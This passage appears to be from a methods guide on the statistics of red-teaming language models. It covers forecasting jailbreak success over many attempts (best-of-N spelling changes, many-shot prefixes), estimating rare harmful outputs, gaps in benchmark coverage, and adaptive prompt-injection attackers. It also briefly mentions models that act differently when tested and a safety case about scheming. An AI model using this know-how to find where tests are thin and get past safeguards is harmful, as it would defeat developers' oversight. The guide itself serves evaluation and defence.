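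Partial pooling often improves the estimates for cells that have run by pulling them towards the average. If a cell's true rate is 10% but it gets three lucky successes in nine, pooling moves the estimate from 33% to 22%, which reduces the winner's curse. But the evaluator cannot tell from the pooled estimate whether she has corrected a lucky result or hidden a real weakness, so she should also look at the raw results and retest any cell where the raw rate and the pooled estimate disagree.

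Predictions for untested cells are still useful as advice about where to test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use their predictions this way, with a second model that estimates how reliable each one is. The fifth rated most reliable had a median error of 1.83 points, and those rated least reliable show which benchmarks most need a real run. In a red-team grid, a cell with a predicted rate of 3% and an upper limit of 40% may be worth testing before one with a predicted rate of 10% and an upper limit of 15%.

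She also needs to check the predictions against cells that she ran but left out of the calculation. After the balanced plan and the pilot, she has enough calls left to run 52 more cells at 45 calls each. She could draw 26 of them at random from the 1,800 untested cells and choose the other 26 from cells whose predicted rates are high or uncertain. For the random cells, she should report the typical error, the largest error, and how often the measured rate fell inside the predicted range. Some of the error will be due to chance, since a measured rate of 10% from 45 calls has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points.

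Even if none of the 26 randomly chosen predictions turned out to be badly wrong, the predictions for up to 11% of the untested cells, or nearly 200, could still be badly wrong at 95% confidence. A low prediction is therefore never enough to clear a cell. Her table of results should keep the cell marked as untested and show the prediction separately.

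## Repeated attempts and rare failures

In any cell she runs, the evaluator can use the next call for a new request or for another attempt at one she has already tried. A new request is better for estimating the average success rate, because responses to the same request are correlated. But she needs repeated attempts to measure how many requests an attacker could break by retrying, which the average does not show.

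### A 1% rate that becomes 63% or stays at 1%

Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts. If every request has a 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts at a request have a 63% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If instead one request in a hundred always succeeds and the other 99 never do, ASR@100 is still 1%, because repeated attempts don't break any more requests. An evaluator who tries each request once can't distinguish these cases, however many requests she tests, because a randomly drawn request has a 1% chance of success in both.

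Most attacks probably fall somewhere in between, and the beta-binomial model describes the whole range. It gives each request its own success rate, drawn from a Beta(α, β) distribution with a mean of α/(α + β), and treats attempts at the same request as independent. If α is small, most requests have rates near zero and a few have much higher ones. The expected share of requests that N attempts will break is

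ASR@N = 1 − [β × (β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)] / [(α + β) × (α + β + 1) × … × (α + β + N − 1)]

If the first attempt at a request succeeds, the chance that a second attempt also succeeds is (α + 1)/(α + β + 1). The average success rate is 1% in every row of the table.

| Success rates of the requests | Chance that a success repeats | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1% | 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
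| Beta(1, 99) | 2% | 50% | 91% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 10% | 22% | 37% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 51% | 5% | 7% |
| 100% for one in a hundred, 0% for the rest | 100% | 1% | 1% |

### Telling the cases apart

Based on the second column, the evaluator can run a small test by repeating the successes. In the running example, one attack with 6 models, 12 languages and 100 requests makes 7,200 combinations. She could draw 2,000 of them at random and try each once. With a 1% success rate she would get about 20 successes, and repeating each of those five times would take 100 more calls. She should expect about one success among the 100 repeats if every combination has a 1% rate, and 100 if a few combinations always work and the rest never do.

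Suppose ten of the repeats succeed. With an average rate m of 1% and a repeat rate r of 10%, the model gives

α + β = (1 − r)/(r − m) = 0.90/0.09 = 10

so α is 0.1, β is 9.9 and ASR@100 is about 22%. The repeat rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which by itself would put ASR@100 anywhere from about 18% to 28%.

However, the forecast also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. If a tenth of the combinations had a 10% success rate and the rest had zero, the average rate would still be 1% and the repeat rate 10%, but ASR@100 would be 10% and further attempts would break no more combinations. To distinguish between these distributions, the evaluator has to repeat some of the failures as well. She could make 100 attempts at each of 50 randomly chosen combinations, and expect to break about 11 under the beta model and 5 under the alternative. That takes 5,000 calls, a quarter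 of her budget, so she could do this for one or two attacks at most.

These 50 combinations also give ASR@k directly for any k up to 100. If s of M stored attempts at a request succeeded, the chance that a random k of them include a success is

1 − C(M − s, k)/C(M, k)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, for example, ASR@5 for that request is 45%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, uses this formula but warns that the attempts have to be genuinely different. In one of its tests, the attack produced the same text every time and the target ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The 100 attempts then differed only through small technical variations in how the server batched its work. The study recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. If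 the result is far below 1, the evaluator has mostly been paying for copies.

### Forecasting success after many attempts

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence, in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, that repeated attempts make a harmful response more likely. They sent each of 159 HarmBench requests to a model up to 10,000 times, randomly changing the spelling and capitalization. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful response to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain text, to 41% within 100 altered attempts and to 78% within 10,000. The alterations contributed as well as the repetition. After 500 attempts, altered prompts had produced harmful responses to between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as resending the plain text had, depending on the model.

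Success grew so smoothly that Hughes and colleagues could fit a curve to it:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rates after 7,200 or 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. They consistently underestimated the rates for the most vulnerable models.

The smooth growth is puzzling at first, because for a single request the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, much faster than this curve. It comes from averaging over requests. The easy ones break early, so later progress depends on how many requests have success rates close to zero. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, showed that under the beta-binomial model the unbroken share falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α). This gives a simple forecast from n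 attempts per request to a larger number N:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

With an ASR@100 of 22% and an α of 0.1, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 38%, close to the 37% in the table.

Feng and colleagues tested the forecast on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.7 points. The obvious alternative, which assumes that each request's measured rate is its true rate, was off by 12 points. It fails because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but less than a 1% chance of producing none in 1,000.

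As with TAP and Best-of-N, the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes started out behind a trained attack called ADV-LLM but led it 93% to 75% after 1,000 attempts.

The main obstacle for the evaluator in the running example is the number of calls, since 100 attempts at each of 159 requests take 15,900 calls for one attack on one model. Smaller samples can still be useful. With 40 requests, the average error was 2.9 points, and in one case Feng and colleagues predicted ASR@50 to within a point from ten attempts per request.

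In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) argue against fitting a straight line to the success curve on logarithmic scales, because all the points on the curve come from the same attempts and so are not independent. Such lines sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. A beta-binomial fit avoids this and also works if some requests get more attempts than others. Their method for dividing attempts sends each new one to the request with the fewest successes so far, and breaks ties in favour of the request with the fewest attempts.

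A request that succeeds a quarter of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts, so measuring its rate more precisely adds nothing to the forecast. In a simplified version of the problem, Kazdan and colleagues show that a request with success rate p should get attempts in proportion to √[p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)], where k is the number of attempts the forecast covers. Requests with p = 1/(2k), or 0.5% for ASR@100, should get the most attempts. Their forecasts were the most accurate of those they compared, on jailbreaks as well as mathematics and programming problems. It is less clear how much of that accuracy came from the allocation, because they could isolate its benefit only in simulations.

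### Forecasting the worst request

A deployed model also receives many more distinct requests than any test contains, and the most dangerous of 100,000 is probably worse than the most dangerous of 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict how much worse. The method starts by measuring each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a single response to it shows the harmful behaviour.

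The prediction relies on extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest values of the score −log(−log p) follow the Gumbel pattern. Under this pattern, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the worst query's −log p by about the same factor. They estimate that factor by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test.

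For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent's magnitude falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst of 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. A developer could therefore predict a serious failure even if none occurred during testing.

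Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that another model had written about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

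Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses every other wording of the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each query and checked them for a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. At 100 responses per query, even a test set of 100 queries would use half of the 20,000 calls in the running example.

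### Estimating the rate of very rare responses

Measuring a single elicitation probability can require many responses. If a prompt produces a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts, the evaluator needs about a million responses to estimate that rate with a standard error equal to 10% of the rate. Three methods from 2026 generate harmful responses more often than the model normally would, then use weights to correct the estimate for this increase.

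Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a "steering vector" to its internal activity, which makes it less likely to refuse. They sample responses from the copy and weight each harmful one by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe copy)

A harmful response with a probability of 1 in a million under the original model and 1 in 1,000 under the copy counts as a thousandth of a harmful response. The average over all the samples is unbiased if the copy can produce every harmful response that the original can.

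*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model. The method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. It makes extra copies of responses in groups that seem to be heading towards harm, keeps fewer in common harmless groups, and adjusts the responses' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Because the responses come from the original model, the evaluator can reuse them if she later widens her definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues did this, most versions of their method stayed within a few per cent of the correct rate, while two methods that had targeted the old definition were off by about 60%.

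In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. The training needs a smooth signal that rises as the event becomes more likely, such as the probability of a particular word.

| Method | Access needed | Saving over ordinary sampling | How the researchers checked it |
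|---|---|---|---|
| Steered copy (Angell and colleagues) | The model's weights | 10 to 20 times fewer responses | 10,000 ordinary responses per request, on models with up to about 14 billion parameters |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | The ability to continue unfinished responses, and preferably the model's internal activity | About 2 times in its best settings | About a million ordinary responses from a tiny story-writing model, and 10,000 per prompt from two larger models |
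| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | The model's weights and a training signal | Over 800 times for rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, including the cost of training | More than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, on models with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters |

The savings are not comparable, because rarer events allow larger savings. The factor of 800 also comes from the least realistic test, which measured whether a given word would appear in the text. Yang and colleagues chose such events because they could calculate the true probabilities accurately, which nobody can do for a harmful response that occurs once in a billion attempts. Even on this test, after training, the estimates for the rarest events could be off by a factor of about 16. On three harmful prompts with rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, the weighted ensemble's average estimates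 were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the steered copy. Each average came from only five runs.

Both methods that use an altered copy can fail without warning, as active testing can with a bad surrogate. If the copy learns only one of several routes to the harmful response, the estimate will look precise but be too low. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a closed model cannot use either method. She could use the weighted ensemble if the provider lets her supply the beginning of a response.

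Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, add that the best estimator depends on which kind of error is worse. In their tests on very small models, a method that tended to overestimate rare probabilities did worse when both kinds of error counted about equally, and better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Penalizing underestimates more heavily seems more appropriate when deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

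A precise estimate of the failure rate for one prompt may be a poor guide to other wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to disguise them. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% under the most effective rewording. An evaluator could not confirm the first rate with 10,000 ordinary responses, but would notice the second after a few. Evaluators looking for rare failures should therefore usually try several wordings before sampling thousands of responses to one.

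### When extrapolation fails

All these forecasts assume that later attempts resemble the ones in the test. Feng and colleagues' α and β apply only to one attack, model, judge and set of requests, and a new type of attack can make them irrelevant. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 altered attempts per request to break 74% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 274 when they put a long series of example conversations before each request. No curve fitted to the original attack could have predicted that drop. Kazdan and colleagues point out that attacks which learn from each refusal also break the assumption of independent attempts.

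A change in the defence can make a forecast too high or too low. If a new filter blocks every attempt at half of the requests, ASR@N can never exceed 50%, but a curve fitted to the old data would keep rising towards 100%. If the developer later removes or loosens a filter, the forecast would be too low. The evaluator should refit the curve after any such change, using at least a small sample of new attempts.

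The judge's errors limit how rare a failure testers can measure. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of its refusals at random. After 100 attempts per request, the measured ASR@100 would be 39%, and after 1,000 attempts almost every request would appear to have produced a harmful response. The beta-binomial model would fit these results perfectly. If instead 1 in 10,000 responses is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, about 92% of its flags are false.

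When flags are this rare, people can check them all. In the last example, 10,000 responses would produce about 11 flags, which take minutes to read. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every apparent jailbreak by hand for this reason, but their search stopped at the first flagged response. When a reviewer rejected the flag, the request counted as unbroken without getting the rest of its 10,000 attempts. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, this made the success rate appear to level off. To avoid a false plateau, the evaluator should resume the attempts whenever a reviewer rejects a flag.

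## What a sparsely tested grid allows one to claim

If the evaluator uses her whole budget and finds no harmful responses, how much she can claim depends on how she spread the calls and whether she chose where to put them at random or for convenience.

### Three clean results

With a success rate of p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

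upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for trials with more than 30 participants. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Suppose first that she draws a cell and a request at random for each of 20,000 calls. The limit on the average success rate over the whole grid is then 3/20,000, or 0.015%. An average that low could still include one cell with a 32% success rate if the rate were zero everywhere else, because 0.32/2,160 is also about 0.015%.

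Now suppose she makes nine calls in every cell, each with a different request drawn at random. This takes 19,440 calls. The limit for a cell is 1 − 0.05^(1/9) = 28%. (The rule of three would give 33%, but it is inaccurate for so few calls.) The limit applies to all 2,160 cells at once without the usual correction for multiple tests, because if even one cell had a rate above 28%, the chance of a clean result over the whole grid would be below 5%. If no call succeeds, she can claim that no attack works reliably anywhere in the grid. But a cell in which 27 of the 100 requests always succeed would still have about a 5% chance of producing no successes.

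Finally, suppose that she picks 200 cells at random and makes 100 calls in each. If K of the 2,160 cells are wholly broken, meaning that every attempt succeeds, the chance that her 200 include none of them is

(1,960/2,160) × (1,959/2,159) × … , with K factors

This is 5.3% for K = 30 and 4.8% for K = 31, so up to 30 broken cells are compatible with the result. The limit is also 30 for cells that fail on only 5% of attempts, because 100 calls would almost certainly expose such a cell.

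| Design | What she can claim with 95% confidence | What could still be there |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 calls at random | The grid's average rate is below 0.015% | One cell at 32% |
| Nine calls in every cell | No cell has a rate above 28% | One cell at 28%, or 33 cells at 1% |
| 100 calls in each of 200 random cells | At most 30 cells are broken, and none of the 200 has a rate above 3% | 30 cells at 100% |

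Thirty wholly broken cells would put the grid's average at 1.4%, more than 90 times the limit from the first design. Concentrating the calls therefore makes sense only if she has to vouch for particular cells, or if each cell takes a lot of work to set up. The number of broken cells that could remain falls quickly as she covers more of the grid. If she could test half of the cells this heavily, at most four broken ones could remain. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about crime reports, where zero burglaries among 99% of a population is much better evidence than zero among 10%.

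### When convenience chose the cells

All three limits rely on random selection. Suppose she has translators for only five of the 12 languages and makes all 20,000 random calls in those 900 cells. The 0.015% limit then applies only to those cells. The other 1,260 had no chance of selection and could fail on every call, which would make the grid's average failure rate 58%.

The other two designs fail in the same way. If she tests 200 cells because they were easy to set up, the remaining 1,960 could all be broken. If she runs every cell but always uses the nine requests she already had in translation, the other 91 requests could succeed every time, and the limit for each cell rises from 28% to 91%. Weights can correct for unequal chances of selection, as in active testing, but not for cells or requests that had no chance of being selected.

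A model's resistance to jailbreaks can differ greatly between types of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. Developers had put most of their effort into the biological requests. An evaluator who tested only those requests and generalized from them would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance to the others.

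The limit also depends on how many real successes the judge misses. The medical guide's first question about any report of zero events is how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the judge misses 23.6% of real successes, as FAR.AI's judges did, the true limit is 0.015%/0.764, or about 0.02%. This correction is small unless the judge misses nearly everything in one language.

### Kaur's evidential ceiling

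An upper limit does not show how far a clean result should change anyone's mind about a model. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the result if the model is unsafe divided by the chance if it is acceptable. For n clean trials, it is

[(1 − unsafe rate)/(1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, an unsafe rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, so the odds fall about 14-fold. If both rates are ten times lower, the ratio is 0.77, and someone who started with even odds would still think the model 44% likely to be unsafe.

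Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a given budget. For a clean result, the ceiling falls as the failures become rarer. Turning the formula round gives the lowest unsafe rate at which N trials can still cut the odds to a fraction τ of what they were:

lowest rate ≈ −ln τ / [N × (1 − r)]

Let r be the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe one. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that anyone can feasibly run, sets r at one half, and asks only that a clean result halve the odds. The lowest unsafe rate for which this is possible is then 0.693/50,000, or about 1.4 in 100,000. No benchmark of that size can provide even this much evidence of safety for rarer failures, and Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for them. With the 20,000 calls in the running example, the lowest rate is about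 7 in 100,000, or 46 in 100,000 if the evaluator wants to cut the odds by a factor of 100.

The formula is sound, but the figure of 100,000 is a judgement about how many trials a developer can run. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of computation, measured on A100-equivalent chips, for an automated search for universal jailbreaks. If a developer could run ten million independent trials, the boundary would be 1.4 in 10 million. Kaur also does not claim that any particular kind of harm falls below the boundary, since nobody has good estimates of those rates.

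The same calculation shows when a single harmful response should outweigh a clean result. If an unsafe model responds harmfully to 0.01% of prompts, one harmful response in a test of 520 prompts nearly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, while a clean result lowers them by only about 3%. If the rate is 1%, a clean result is the stronger evidence, and even one harmful response lowers the odds that the model is unsafe, because an unsafe model would have produced about five.

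### Why a high success rate is not enough

Kaur's formula works for any test, including an adaptive search, if the two rates are the test's chances of finding harm in an unsafe model and in an acceptable one. With rates of 90% and 10%, one clean run of the search described earlier cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. A benchmark with rates of 0.1% and 0.05% per prompt would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same. The search with rates of 90% and 85% would need six clean runs.

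An attack that breaks nearly everything is therefore much more useful for demonstrating a weakness than for showing that a model lacks one. Kaur's percentages are illustrative. Real ones are hard to get because measuring the second rate requires a model that everyone accepts as safe.

### Are the trials independent?

The rule of three and Kaur's boundary both assume independent trials. If the evaluator draws every cell and request at random, the trials are independent for a claim about the grid and her own 100 requests, even if the cells are similar. They may not be independent for a claim about harmful requests in general, because she reuses each request about 200 times. If two attempts at the same request have a correlation of 0.1, her limit rises from 0.015% to about 0.10% under the beta-binomial model.

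Adaptive attacks depart much further from independence. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an automated attacker that tried to make a model reveal secrets, revising its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Only a filter written in ordinary software, which checked each response before the user saw it, held, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

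The rule of three would put the filter's leak rate below 0.02% if the 15,000 attacks were independent, but each attack built on the ones before it. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If the attacks had come from 50 separate campaigns of 300, the upper limit would be 5.8% per campaign. Understanding how such a filter works and which leaks it can recognise is probably a better reason to trust it.

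A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. All 20,000 results would then share this source of error, and neither random sampling nor more calls of the same kind would do much to correct it.

### Gaps inside the grid and attacks outside it

An untested cell inside the grid could have been drawn, so the clean results above limit how bad such cells can be as a group. They don't limit how bad a 31st attack could be, because it had no chance of being drawn. Statistically, it is like the seven languages without translators, except that the evaluator may not know it exists.

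In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the usual tests miss. They collected 2,521 distinct attacks from 932 papers and sorted them by what the attacker wants and which layer of defence the attack gets around. This gave a 4 × 6 matrix of 24 cells, each much broader than a cell in the running example. They then looked for public benchmarks that test each cell.

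| Attacker's aim | Direct instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images or audio | Instructions planted in outside data | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | HarmBench (partly) | HarmBench | HarmBench | HarmBench (partly) | None | None |
| Misuse of tools | None | None | None | None | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | None |
| Stolen information | None | None | None | None | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | None |
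| Disrupted service | None | None | None | None | None | None |

At least 18 of the 24 cells have no standardised public test. Adding three more benchmarks, including AdvBench, covered no further cells. Most of the untested cells correspond to known attacks, since the researchers found published attacks for 19 of the 24 cells. One attack that disrupts service makes a model generate 46 times as much text as usual, which raises the cost of running it. All 30 attacks in the running example aim at harmful output, so even the full grid of 1,080,000 calls would test only cells in the first row.

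The count depends on how the researchers drew the matrix. When a second language model re-sorted 200 of the attacks, it chose the same cell for 80.5% of them. The benchmarks cover cells that contain about 80% of the attack types, because they test the areas that researchers have studied most. Private test suites may fill some gaps. The last row has no public test, however coverage is counted.

Attackers who adapt to the target can also use attacks that are not in the grid. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two earlier studies of adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 50% of the time against eight published defences in one study and more than 90% of the time against twelve in the other. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that had stopped nearly all of a fixed list of attacks let through up to 50% once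 the attacker could revise its text. The adaptive tests used 40 cases chosen because the model was vulnerable to them, so the 50% overstates the rate for ordinary cases.

A clean result also depends on the attacker's skill, and may not hold against a more capable attacker a year later. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that an adaptive attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios, while an existing attack broke 2. That difference could be chance, but the study also found that defenders held out less often as the model running the attack became more capable.

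The zeros on FAR.AI's leaderboard show that a grid can record no successful attacks even when an attack outside it works. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) announced the zeros. Five days later, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), co-written by FAR.AI's chief executive, Gleave, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. The two statements do not conflict, because the leaderboard covers only its own library.

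A developer can cover more of the grid by sampling from real use. OpenAI drew past ChatGPT conversations at random, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final response to each, and estimated that about 8.6 in 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. This method ties test results to real use, which most benchmarks don't do. The sample includes only users who allow their data to be used this way, and it excludes conversations with images. It also can't include attacks that nobody had tried yet.

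### How much does a clean result prove?

Some researchers give clean results little weight. Xu and colleagues argue that a success rate alone doesn't show whether an attack works consistently or carries over to other models. Past tests also give reason to doubt a clean result. AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although some now take experts much longer to find. An evaluator might therefore begin with odds of 20 to 1 that a new model has a universal jailbreak. If a search that found none cut those odds by a factor of nine, the chance that one exists would still be 69%.

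Kaur calls the view that benchmarks are nearly worthless an overcorrection. The example partly supports both sides, since the search provided real evidence but the evaluator should still expect a jailbreak. The evaluator can calculate how much weight to give a clean result, but the conclusion also depends on the starting odds.

A third group would count clean results only as part of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing one such argument, as described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it did poorly on tests of stealth and awareness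 of its situation. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model could not reliably do those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack those abilities in deployment. They also found the stealth tests less independent of one another than their number suggested.

Barrett and colleagues add that industries such as aviation and nuclear power never rely on product tests alone. They argue that tests of a model's outward behaviour cannot by themselves justify a very high-stakes decision, even if they find no problems. The developer also has to show how it looked for hazards, who oversees the system, and what would happen if a safeguard failed.

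The main disagreement with Kaur is over whether to use numbers. Barrett and colleagues decided against publishing likelihood ratios because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording doubts about a safety case, warns that numerical confidence can create an illusion of rigour. Kaur's likelihood ratio does depend on two assumed rates, and Kaur leaves open how to combine it with other kinds of evidence.

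Most of this objection does not apply to the limits in the running example, because random selection and a checked judge are enough to justify them. These limits are the right basis for a claim about the grid. A decision to release a model also depends on attacks outside the grid, so the evaluator needs the wider argument for that decision, and her limits are one part of it.

### Wording the claim

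The table gives model wordings for the clean results above. The weak versions are true but leave out what the test achieved.

| Test | Weak | Fair | Overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 random calls | "We found no harmful responses." | "We drew 20,000 calls at random from 2,160 cells and 100 requests, and our judge flagged none. Allowing for the successes it misses, the average rate over this grid is below 0.02% (95% confidence)." | "These models resist jailbreaks in 12 languages." |
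| Nine calls in every cell | "No attack succeeded in a small test." | "No attack succeeded in nine attempts in any cell. We can rule out success rates above 28% in a cell, but not lower ones." | "We tested every combination and found them all safe." |
| 200 random cells | "We tested 9% of the grid and found nothing." | "We made 100 attempts in each of 200 randomly chosen cells, and none succeeded. Up to 30 of the 2,160 cells could still be broken." | "Extensive testing shows that none of the 30 attacks works." |
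| 900 convenient cells | "Our results are preliminary." | "No attack succeeded in the five languages for which we had translators. We have no evidence about the other seven." | "The average rate over the grid is below 0.015%." |

Developers' own statements vary in the same way. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests "on our set of cyber jailbreak evaluations", compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That wording limits the claim to one set of tests, though readers would also need to know how many requests were tested and how many attempts were made at each. In a safety overview, OpenAI calls the same model "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than its predecessor. OpenAI cites internal and external testing but doesn't limit the claim to the attacks tested, so a reader could easily apply it to attacks that nobody tried.

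Medical researchers have a useful convention for reporting events that were never observed. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system* gives an upper limit on the rate of each complication that did not occur, and adds that these limits "do not establish that the true event rate equals zero".

### What to report

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials. None gave the information needed to correct for correlated trials. An evaluator with a sparsely tested grid should report at least the following:

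- The full list of attacks, models, languages and requests, with the cells she ran, the cells she didn't, and the rule that chose between them. If the cells had unequal chances of selection, she should give those chances.
- The number of successes and the number of attempts, counted in the same unit, with the number of attempts per request. For an adaptive search, she should also give the number of separate campaigns.
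- The judge's rates of missed successes and false alarms, by language and attack if possible, and who supplied the labels that she checked it against.
- The upper limit and its confidence level, with an adjusted limit if the claim goes beyond her own requests.
- The rates for individual attacks as well as the average, and the results of retests. Cisco (2026) warns that a low average over multi-turn attacks can hide large differences between strategies.
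- The result of the same test on a model with known weaknesses, so that readers can tell whether the test would have found anything.
- Predicted rates in a separate column from measured ones.
- The kinds of attack that she left out, whether her attackers could adapt to the target, and how many attempts they had.
- The exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the changes that would make the result out of date. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, and AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.
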